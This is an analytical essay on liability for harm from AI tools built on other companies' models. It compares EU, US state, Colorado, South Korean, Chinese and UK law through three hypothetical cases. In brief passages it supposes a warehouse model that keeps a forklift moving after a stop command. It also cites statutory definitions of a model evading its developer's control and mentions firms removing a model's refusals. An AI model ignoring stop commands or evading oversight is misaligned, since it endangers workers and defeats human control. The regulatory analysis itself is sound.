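An injured worker would struggle to explain what happened inside a language model. The directive therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

This duty applies only to defendants. If the worker sues just the logistics firm, the directive gives no access to logs on the model provider's servers. Suing the provider as well would let the worker seek those logs, if the provider still has them.

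Courts also have to presume certain facts, unless the defendant disproves them.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has to provide |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
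| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely |

A breach of regulation can help a victim through the presumption about safety requirements. The directive's recitals specifically include products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. If the warehouse system is high-risk because it ranks staff, missing logs could make the injured worker's case much easier. If it assigns staff only by availability and permits, the AI Act requires no such logs, and the worker does not have that advantage after an identical accident.

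A model provider's breach of Article 53 would help the worker less. A missing copyright policy would be irrelevant to a forklift accident. Missing information about the model's limitations would be more relevant, but a court might not regard a documentation duty as a safety requirement. The worker could still rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, which the recitals explicitly connect with AI.

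### Who can claim in the three cases

The directive entitles only natural persons to compensation, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes property "used exclusively for professional purposes".

| Loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Farmer's dead crop, grown for sale | No, professional property |
| Neighbour's private garden, killed by the same spray | Yes, if the app was defective |
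| Illness from drinking the polluted water | Yes, if the app was defective |
| Insects and fish in the stream | No, unless they are someone's non-professional property |
| Warehouse worker's injury | Yes |
| Warehouse operator's damaged stock | No |
| Habitat of the protected species | No |

The farmer has no claim under the directive for the lost crop, even though crop loss is the damage one would expect from a bad farm app. If the farm is a company, it has no claim under the directive at all. A farmer who grew some of the vegetables for the family could argue that the plot had a mixed use, which the directive covers, but this argument won't help a farmer with 100 hectares of wheat.

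National law may cover more kinds of damage than the directive. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), the Court of Justice allowed France to extend its product liability rules to professional property because the old directive did not regulate such damage. The new directive's recitals also put such property outside its scope, so the same reasoning may still apply.

Even the neighbour with the dead garden faces a dispute over whether bad advice is a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed wrong health advice, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Information is still not a product under the new directive, so the software firm could argue that the herbicide dose it recommended is information.

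This argument should probably fail. Unlike a newspaper, which prints a sentence that somebody wrote, the app produces the dose by running software, and the directive expressly covers damage that software causes when it runs. The judge in *Garcia* drew a comparable line, treating the app in that case as a product only where the claims arose from its design and not from the ideas it expressed. A European court will have to decide which side of the line a generated herbicide dose falls on.

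The worker has the strongest case. They can claim medical costs and lost income, plus pain and suffering where national law compensates for it. In countries such as Germany, statutory accident insurance would pay for much of this first. The insurer could then take over the worker's claim and pursue the companies, with more money and time for a lawsuit than most workers have.

In the habitat case, the ecological consultancy counts as the manufacturer of its tool because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. But nobody has suffered injury or property damage, so nobody has a claim.

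### Contracts and their limits

The farmer can still sue the software firm for breach of contract, and contract law can cover an ordinary business loss such as a dead crop. The usual obstacle is the firm's terms. If the app costs €400 a year and the terms limit liability to one year's fees, a farmer who loses a €60,000 crop recovers only €400. EU law on unfair terms protects consumers, not businesses, though some countries protect businesses too. German courts, for example, often refuse to apply standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence, even between two companies.

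The farmer has no contract with the model provider. The software firm has at most a licence, and common open-source licences supply software "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law permits.

Suppliers of commercial models typically limit their liability too, often to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the logistics firm pays €2,000 a month, the limit is €24,000. This can't reduce the worker's own claim under the directive, but it can affect what the firm recovers from the model provider. If the firm pays the worker €500,000 and the provider is responsible for half, the provider will offer only €24,000 of its €250,000 share.

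It is uncertain who would win. The directive leaves recovery between companies mainly to national law, but it expressly lets companies that use a small software manufacturer's components agree not to recover compensation from that manufacturer. The logistics firm could reasonably argue that this permission would be unnecessary if large suppliers could make the same agreement. A court could equally find that national law still lets two businesses divide their losses as they like. A small tool builder should probably insure for the whole amount.

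In the habitat case, a contract could protect the consultancy's client. If someone discovers the species halfway through construction and the authority stops the work, the client could claim the cost of the delay. If nobody discovers it in time, the client may have lost nothing.

### Negligence

The directive leaves national negligence law in place, and that law can cover damage to professional property. The farmer would have to prove that a company was careless. The farmer would have a fairly good case against the software firm if it sold a herbicide adviser without checking its answers against product labels.

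The case against the model provider is much weaker, because it had little reason to test herbicide doses. The case would be stronger if the provider knew that its model confused units of measurement and kept this from tool builders. Breaching Article 53 in this way could be evidence of carelessness. In Germany, breaking a law meant to protect individuals can itself create liability, but Article 53 is probably not such a law, since the information it requires goes to authorities and tool builders.

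Either company would also blame the farmer. EU pesticide law requires users to follow the conditions on a product's label, so a farmer who sprays more than the label allows has broken the law, whatever the app recommended. A court could reduce or refuse the compensation for that reason.

### Damage to nature

The Environmental Liability Directive (2004/35/EC) covers serious damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. Public authorities enforce it, and it gives private parties no compensation. The duty to prevent and repair damage falls on the operator, the person or company that runs or controls the activity causing it.

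The farmer is the operator in the case of the polluted stream. The directive lists pesticide use as a risky activity, for which operators are liable even if they are not at fault. The farmer who lost the crop may therefore also have to pay to restore the stream, if the pollution significantly affects the water's condition. Farmers can avoid this cost by showing that a third party caused the damage even though appropriate safety measures were in place, but that will be hard for a farmer who never checked the label. The directive leaves national law to divide the cost between a product's user and its producer.

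Neither the software firm nor the model provider runs the farm, so neither is likely to be an operator.

In the habitat case, the operator is probably the company that builds on the site. Ordinary construction is not on the list, so the company is liable only if it was at fault and the loss significantly affects the conservation of the species or habitat. Planning permission would not necessarily protect it, because the directive exempts certain authorised damage only if someone identified the harmful effects beforehand, and the survey missed them. But the company relied on a professional survey, so it has a good argument that it was not careless. If anyone was careless, it was the consultancy, which did not run the construction site.

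France goes further. Since 2016, its civil code has required whoever is responsible for ecological damage to repair it, and public bodies and certain environmental associations can sue. Such a claim could succeed against the consultancy. One against a model provider is also possible in principle, but the claimant would have to show that the original model caused the species to be missed.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

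In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

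Opponents argued that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and that the EU should first see how those worked. Supporters, including Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, objected that victims would now face different negligence rules in each country. In a 2024 study for the Parliament, Philipp Hacker had recommended expanding the proposal to cover general-purpose AI.

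The overlap argument is convincing in the injured worker's case, because the worker can use the disclosure duty and presumptions in the Product Liability Directive, but not in the case of the farmer, whose crop that directive excludes. Even so, the withdrawn proposal would have helped the farmer only a little. The farmer could not have used its new right to disclosure, because the crop adviser is not a high-risk system. The farmer would also still have had to prove that the software firm or the model provider was at fault, and a court could have presumed the causal link only if it considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

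## Do other countries assign responsibility differently?

The farmer with the dead crop would do no better under the American laws written for AI developers. California, New York and Illinois each have a statute for the companies that train the largest models, but these laws don't compensate people harmed by a specialised tool. Colorado instead regulates decisions about people, South Korea mainly regulates listed uses, China regulates services for the public, and the United Kingdom relies mostly on laws that predate AI.

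### Three state laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that compute. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model. The report has to give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way for the public to contact the company, but it doesn't have to give the model's accuracy on any subject.

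Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports.

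| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

An injured worker can't use these laws to sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's amendment (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) expressly excludes a private right to sue but leaves people's rights under other laws intact.

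In the earlier example, the crop adviser's model took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is too little for any of the three laws to cover it, by a factor of about 140. The commercial model in the warehouse system may well be large enough to be covered.

### Why a ruined crop is not catastrophic

The three states define catastrophic risk in virtually identical terms, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

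- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Reaching $1 billion would take about 16,700 ruined crops worth $60,000 each. Suppose a model update gave the same wrong herbicide dose to 20,000 farms, and a court accepted this as one incident. The damage would be $1.2 billion, but the model would only have given bad advice, which is not on the list. The definition also excludes risk from information people can easily find elsewhere, though a wrong dose probably isn't on any product label.

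The EU's definition of systemic risk is slightly more likely to cover a defect shared by tools built on the same model, because it doesn't list particular kinds of behaviour. The American states' definition excludes ordinary errors, however widespread. California's legislature excluded them deliberately, since the findings at the start of SB 53 describe a law that covers the most advanced models and avoids burdening smaller companies.

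### One injury can require a report

Frontier developers also have to report "critical safety incidents", some of which have a much lower threshold. A single death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights.

The statutes don't define loss of control. If the warehouse model misjudges an aisle and sends a forklift down it, that would naturally be called a mistake. But if the model keeps the forklift moving after the logistics firm's software sends a stop command, that could fairly be called loss of control, and the model's developer would have to report the injury. The EU duty to report serious incidents is broader here because it also covers serious harm from an ordinary malfunction.

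The worker probably wouldn't see the report, since all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

### How the state laws treat fine-tuned versions

All three states decide whether a model is large enough by adding the compute from its original training to the compute from later fine-tuning. At first sight, this could cover a tiny firm. If the firm uses 10^18 FLOP to fine-tune a model on farm data, and the model's original training took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the total is over the threshold.

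California and New York avoid this result by defining a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the firm has used only its own 10^18 FLOP. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has slightly looser wording, referring to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. A court would probably read it the same way, because Illinois largely copied the other two states.

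The original developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of its own model, but it doesn't have to describe what its customers have changed. Making a model available for modification, or for combination with other software, still counts as deploying it. The law therefore covers a catastrophe that happens through another company's tool if the model materially contributed to it. The three states make developers consider what others build, but only in relation to catastrophes.

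New York's original act also covered some smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered such a model only if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definitions don't mention distillation, so a specialised model made this way is now covered only if it meets the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as any other model.

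### The fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to making developers responsible for other companies' versions. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become its developer.

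For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the EU's one-third test gives a threshold of 3.3 × 10^25, almost the same as the California bill's 3 × 10^25. The two differ more for larger models. At 10^27 FLOP, the EU threshold rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original compute. The bill would have let a state agency set a new threshold from 2027.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi summarised the bill as keeping the original developer responsible for models fine-tuned by anyone below the threshold. But the bill included fine-tuned copies among the "derivatives" that the original developer had to consider only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out nearly all fine-tuning, which can't have been the intention.

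Derivatives also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, which arguably describes the warehouse system. The developer would have had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of conduct, or comparably serious harm. So the bill would not have helped in a case where one worker was injured, even though it connected the model provider to the tool more firmly than any of the laws that followed.

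In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them.

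Newsom's point about specialised models fits the crop adviser well. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the same 10^26 threshold, adds a revenue threshold for most duties, and replaces the duty of reasonable care with duties to publish and report. These changes address the complaint about burdens but do nothing about small models. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that Newsom convened an expert group after the veto to develop a new approach. The law states that models from smaller companies may need further legislation, and it requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

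### Colorado and decisions about people

Colorado's law applies regardless of a model's size. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law imposes no duty of care and requires no yearly impact assessments.

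Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. Tools for herbicide dosing, forklift routing and wildlife surveys fall outside it. The law also excludes routine scheduling and workflow management, so the warehouse system is covered only if its ranking of workers influences a decision such as hiring or pay.

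Within this narrow field, Colorado's law defines more clearly than the EU's when a component supplier is responsible. The supplier is a "developer" only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for such decisions. It is not a developer if someone built the component into the tool without the supplier's "actual knowledge". A provider that releases an open model therefore has no duties for a hiring tool it has never heard of. This is fair to providers, but it gives them a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

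Whether a change counts as a modification also depends on purpose. A company becomes a developer if it deliberately changes a tool's intended use so that it starts to influence these decisions. The original developer is no longer responsible when an unaffiliated company changes the intended use. The amount of compute is irrelevant, so a change to a settings file could shift responsibility even though a month of fine-tuning might not.

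Colorado also requires developers to tell deployers about updates that are likely to affect a tool's output, including changes to model parameters. Such notice would have helped the logistics firm when its model stopped writing "occupied". But developers have to notify only deployers, not other companies in the chain, and only about tools that make or influence decisions about people.

In Colorado, courts hearing discrimination cases must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, which protects a small customer from a large supplier's standard terms. These rules don't cover physical injury or crop damage, where ordinary liability law applies.

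### Federal bills and state laws

Two bills in the US Congress would change liability in opposite directions. One, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers for defective design or missing warnings. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer. The bill sets no compute threshold for such modifications, so the firm behind the crop adviser could take on a developer's liability by fine-tuning the model.

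Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers make mistakes with AI tools in their work for clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model's design and limitations. If the bill counted ecologists among those professionals, it could shield the developer of the model behind the habitat survey tool and leave the consultancy liable for the missed species. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026.

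The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, reported in June that neither Congress nor a court had overridden any of these laws, and no general override seems to have passed since.

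Overriding the state AI laws would make little difference to the three cases, because those laws hardly cover them. It would matter far more if Congress also restricted ordinary state liability law, which allowed the component claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead.

### South Korea's high-impact uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, has two triggers for its duties. The main one is "high-impact" use, meaning use in a listed area that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, and evaluations such as hiring and loan decisions. It doesn't include farm advice or nature surveys. The government can add areas by decree, more easily than the EU can, but the definition would still require a danger to people.

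Under the government's implementing decree, the other trigger is training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP. A company with such a system must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor safety incidents.

The act distinguishes companies that develop and supply AI from companies that use it to offer their own products or services. The logistics firm is in the second group. When either kind of company supplies high-impact AI, its duties include having a risk management plan, ensuring human supervision, and explaining results as far as technically possible. The warehouse operator, which only buys and runs the finished system, appears to be a "user" with none of these duties. In the EU, the same operator can have duties as a deployer.

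Under a 2025 draft of the decree, a company that built a tool on another company's system would count as having met the requirements if the system's developer had already met them and the tool builder had not significantly changed the system's function. This avoids duplicate work, but it suits finished systems better than general models, because a model provider can hardly have assessed the risk of forklift collisions in a warehouse it knows nothing about.

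The warehouse system could be high-impact if it evaluates workers in a way that seriously affects their rights. Its forklifts are less likely to qualify, because the transport category seems to cover roads, railways and similar networks. The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### China's rules for services to the public

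China assigns responsibility mainly to whoever offers a generative AI service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, define a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer such a service, including through an API. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model is therefore itself a provider, even if it hasn't fine-tuned the model.

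Under China's AI law, providers are responsible for the content their services generate and must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable. The crop adviser would clearly be covered, since any farmer can subscribe to it. China's is the only AI law discussed here that gives the software firm a duty about the accuracy of ordinary farm advice, although its wording is too general to specify an acceptable error rate.

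The Measures don't cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They wouldn't cover the ecological consultancy's internal tool, and they probably wouldn't cover warehouse software sold only to businesses.

Some public services must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. If an app directly calls a model that has already done this, its builder can usually complete a simpler local registration instead. The state thus checks the model once and still knows who runs each app. Both procedures mostly cover prohibited content, so they are unlikely to reveal a wrong herbicide dose.

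In February 2024 a Chinese court, the Guangzhou Internet Court, ruled against a company in a copyright case because its website generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman. The website used another firm's model, but the court treated the company as a provider and ordered it to prevent further infringing pictures and pay 10,000 yuan. The company had not trained the model, so the court refused to order it to delete Ultraman from the training data, and the ruling left the model unchanged.

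Compensation for plain mistakes is harder to get. In a case that became public in January 2026, a user sued over false information a chatbot gave about a university campus. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. He lost, partly because the company had warned users about errors and taken common technical measures to reduce them. A Chinese farmer might therefore have to prove that the software firm was careless. The EU's new directive, by contrast, treats software as a product, though it does not cover the farmer's crop.

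### The United Kingdom's sector regulators

The UK has no general law on AI. In a 2023 white paper, the government gave existing regulators five non-binding principles, including safety and accountability, to apply in their own fields. A later government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law seems to have passed by late 2026.

Responsibility therefore depends on who already has duties in a given field. For the warehouse, that is mainly the employer. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, has said that the law covers AI and that it expects employers to include AI in their risk assessments.

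A regulator for each sector makes sense for the harms in the three cases, because a warehouse inspector knows more about forklifts than an AI office does. But if a defect in one model affects warehouses, farms and surveys, each regulator sees only the effects in its own sector, and none of them supervises model providers as such. In the white paper, the government acknowledged that it was unclear how responsibility should be divided along the AI supply chain, and decided not to intervene at that stage.

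### Laws that apply with or without AI

In each of the three cases, an older law makes somebody near the harm responsible, and it doesn't matter whether they used AI.

In the crop adviser example, US federal pesticide law prohibits using a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". As in the EU, the app's advice doesn't excuse a farmer who exceeds the label dose. Farmers may generally use less than that dose unless the label forbids it. Regulators can fine a farmer only after a written warning or an earlier citation. The farmer might not face a separate penalty for the polluted stream, because the Clean Water Act's permit rules exempt rainwater that runs off fields.

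Putting the duty on the farmer is reasonable, since the farmer has the label and can check the dose in a minute. It is less reasonable when a sprayer sets the dose automatically.

British law is unusually helpful to the injured warehouse worker. If a defect in equipment injures an employee and is a third party's fault, the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 treats the employer as negligent too. The worker would still have to prove the defect and show that somebody was at fault, but wouldn't have to establish whether it was the forklift's manufacturer, the logistics firm or the model provider. Employers must also carry insurance for such claims.

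It is less certain that a fault in software on a distant server makes the forklift defective. But the courts have interpreted "equipment" broadly, and in 1993 the House of Lords held that it included a flagstone. The employer, or its insurer, can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the defect. The companies argue about the model among themselves, as they should, and the worker doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

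In the habitat case, 2017 regulations for England and Wales make it an offence to damage or destroy a breeding site or resting place of certain protected animals, such as bats and great crested newts. The prosecution doesn't have to prove intent, and planning permission is not a defence. The builder can therefore be guilty even though the survey found nothing. The rule comes from EU law, and EU countries have similar rules.

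In 2020 a court fined the housebuilder Bellway Homes £600,000 for destroying a bat roost in London. Bellway knew about the roost from earlier surveys. A builder misled by a faulty survey would probably get a much smaller fine, if anyone prosecuted. The consultancy that did the survey would not normally be guilty of this offence, because it would not have destroyed the roost itself.

None of these three rules directly places a duty on the model provider. They give farmers, employers and builders a reason to check their tools and demand better ones, which can put pressure on toolmakers and eventually on model providers. This works best when the user can recognise a bad answer. A farmer can check an answer against the label, but a builder with no ecological training can't tell that a survey has missed a newt.

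The table shows what triggers each law and what would probably follow in the three cases.

| Law | Trigger | Crop adviser | Warehouse system | Habitat survey tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | None, the model is too small | Model developer reports the injury only if it lost control of the model or someone tampered with the weights | None, a missed species is not a listed harm |
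| Colorado, from January 2027 | Important decisions about people | None | Duties if worker rankings influence hiring or pay | None |
| South Korea | Listed high-impact use, or at least 10^26 FLOP | None | Possible duties for the logistics firm if the system evaluates workers | None |
| China | Offering generative AI to the public | Software firm must try to make its advice accurate | Probably none | None |
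| US pesticide law | Spraying against the label | Farmer responsible | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| UK employers' liability law | Injury from defective work equipment | Not relevant | Employer responsible if anyone in the chain was at fault | Not relevant |
| Species protection law in England and Wales | Destroying a protected breeding or resting site | Not relevant | Not relevant | Builder responsible |

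## Would heavier duties on model providers close the gaps?

Heavier duties on model providers would help most with defects that many tools share. They would help much less with an outdated herbicide label or an unfamiliar habitat, because the provider rarely knows enough about either. Supporters and opponents of such duties often have different kinds of fault in mind.

### What companies and campaigners have asked for

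Most of the positions date from the negotiations over the AI Act. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral AI, argued in November 2023 that the law should regulate only applications. He pointed out that governments ban malware but not C, a programming language people can use to write it. Mensch expected rules for applications to improve the models anyway, because tool builders would prefer models that made it easier to comply.

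The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued the opposite in April 2023, along with dozens of other signatories. They said that developers' choices about data and design affect every later product, and that a standard disclaimer should not let developers pass responsibility to their customers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, also wanted duties on the makers of large models. It warned that small firms would otherwise have to do the compliance work for models they did not control.

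Open-source developers cared more about exemptions. In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face and several allies asked lawmakers not to treat someone who shares a component in a public repository like a company that sells a product. The exemptions in the final Act largely meet this request.

More recent demands from industry have been about timing. Teichmann reports that the trade associations BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope wanted enforcement to wait until companies had enough guidance and standards. Teichmann favours publishing the guidance faster over suspending the rules.

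### Do rules for tools also improve the models?

An economic model suggests that Mensch's prediction, though plausible, can fail. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it. The company chooses how safe to make the AI model, the specialist can then make it safer, and the two share the revenue from the finished tool.

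This example uses the simplest version of their model, with invented numbers. Safety is a single quantity, and buyers pay 4 for each unit of it in the finished tool. The companies split this revenue equally. Each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds, so adding 1 unit costs 1 and adding 2 units costs 4.

| Minimum safety required by law | Safety of the model | Safety of the finished tool | Model provider's profit | Tool builder's profit |
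|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the finished tool only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 for the model and 2.4 for the finished tool | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In the second row, the provider knows that the tool builder must reach 1.8, so the provider stops spending on safety and still collects half the revenue. The finished tool is less safe than it would be without any rule. When both companies face a minimum, as in the third row, the tool is safer and both earn more, because neither can leave the safety work to the other.

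The result depends on the rule for tools being weak. A minimum safety level of 2.4 for the tool builder alone would also produce a tool with that level of safety, but it would leave the builder with no profit. The example also fixes the split of revenue, while Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it.

This analysis is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that buyers can recognise a safer tool and will pay more for it, which is doubtful for a farmer choosing between two apps. It also assumes that either the model provider or the tool's developer can fix a safety problem. That may be true when a model confuses units, but general safety work by the provider won't teach the model what a Portuguese herbicide label says.

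The warning is still relevant to the EU, which will require high-risk systems to be accurate but sets no minimum accuracy for the general-purpose models inside them. If the accuracy requirement turns out to be weak, model providers could leave their customers to make the systems accurate.

### Three ways to regulate modified models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risks that arise when one company modifies another's model.

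The most direct option is to regulate the companies that modify models. They might have to register, update the model's documentation, test their version, restore weakened safeguards and report incidents to the original developer. A regulator could then act against the company that created the risk. The main difficulty is the number of companies. By early 2025, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. In *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain*, written before the European Commission introduced its one-third criterion, Bertuzzi (2024) thought the AI Office was unlikely to have the capacity to monitor so many fine-tuners. Bertuzzi expected it to concentrate on the largest providers and look further down the chain only when something went wrong.

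A government could instead make the original developers responsible for limiting the risks of modification. They might have to test what happens when someone fine-tunes their model, monitor fine-tuning on their servers, vet customers, or block any modification above, for example, 10% of the original training compute. This would involve far fewer companies, and several large developers say they already do some of it. But many of these measures are impractical once people have downloaded a model. The measures could also lead developers to store customers' data for longer or forbid useful modifications. If the rules bound only the developer, it could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is barred from doing.

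The third option is to add no new regulation and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Liability law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, but victims often struggle to prove what went wrong, and courts develop the law slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance now for both original developers and those who modify their models, and that any rules for original developers cover the risks of modification. They also recommend that regulators watch for harm from modified models. If regulators find enough of it, they should regulate only companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reasons to think the risk has become unacceptable. These companies would have to register and show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with that risk.

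This would cover a firm that strips the refusals from a powerful model, but it would probably miss the crop adviser, because the software firm has not knowingly weakened any safeguard and the model it uses may be too small for the original regime. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that preventing accidents may require different measures from preventing deliberate misuse, mainly giving everyone in the chain up-to-date information.

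### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann starts from the companies' positions instead of from the modification, and uses four principles to divide duties between them:

- Control: a company answers for what it can change. The provider controls the training, and the deployer controls who uses the tool and how.
- Foreseeability: a company looks for the harms it can reasonably expect. A provider can expect invented facts in general, while a tool builder can expect wrong doses.
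- Benefit: a company that earns money from AI pays part of the cost of making it safe.
- Capability: a company does what its staff, equipment and access to the model allow.

Teichmann suggests that a small company fine-tuning an open model might document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, while the original provider makes fundamental improvements. In disputes between the two, he asks which one controls the faulty part and can repair it.

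The benefit principle helps least in deciding which company should bear a duty, because every company in a commercial chain benefits. The other three principles can place the duty on different companies, as they do when a wrong herbicide dose comes from the base model.

### What it costs to repair a fault

One way to resolve such conflicts is to ask who can prevent the harm most cheaply. All the figures in this example are invented.

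Suppose a model sometimes makes mistakes converting pounds per acre into kilograms per hectare, and 1,000 tools use that model. The provider can correct the model for €200,000, or each tool builder can add its own unit check for €2,000, for a total of €2 million. Correcting the model is cheaper if more than 100 tools depend on it.

Suppose a country lowers the permitted dose of one herbicide. A tool builder that sells to farmers there can check its app against the new label for €3,000. If the model provider had to do similar checks for 40 sectors in 27 countries, it would need 1,080 checks, costing €3.24 million. It would have to repeat them whenever a rule changed, and many would be for tools that nobody had built.

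| Fault | Cost if the model provider deals with it | Cost if tool builders deal with it | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion, shared by 1,000 tools | €200,000 | €2 million | Tool builders report the defect, and the provider corrects it or warns everyone |
| New label rule in one country | €3.24 million to cover every sector and country | €3,000 | The tool builder checks the label, and the provider states that it has not |

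The provider may not know about the conversion error until somebody reports it. A single report from a farm software firm makes the harm foreseeable, and the provider already controls the cause and can repair it. Three of Teichmann's principles then support holding the provider responsible. A duty to act on credible reports would therefore be much easier to justify than a duty to predict every error the model might make in farming.

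Repairs are more expensive when models are downloaded. Suppose each of the 1,000 tool builders has to spend €500 on installing and testing the corrected model. The total rises to €700,000, which is still well below €2 million, but the provider's repair would be worthwhile only if at least 134 tools used the model. A firm that has fine-tuned its copy may also have to repeat the fine-tuning.

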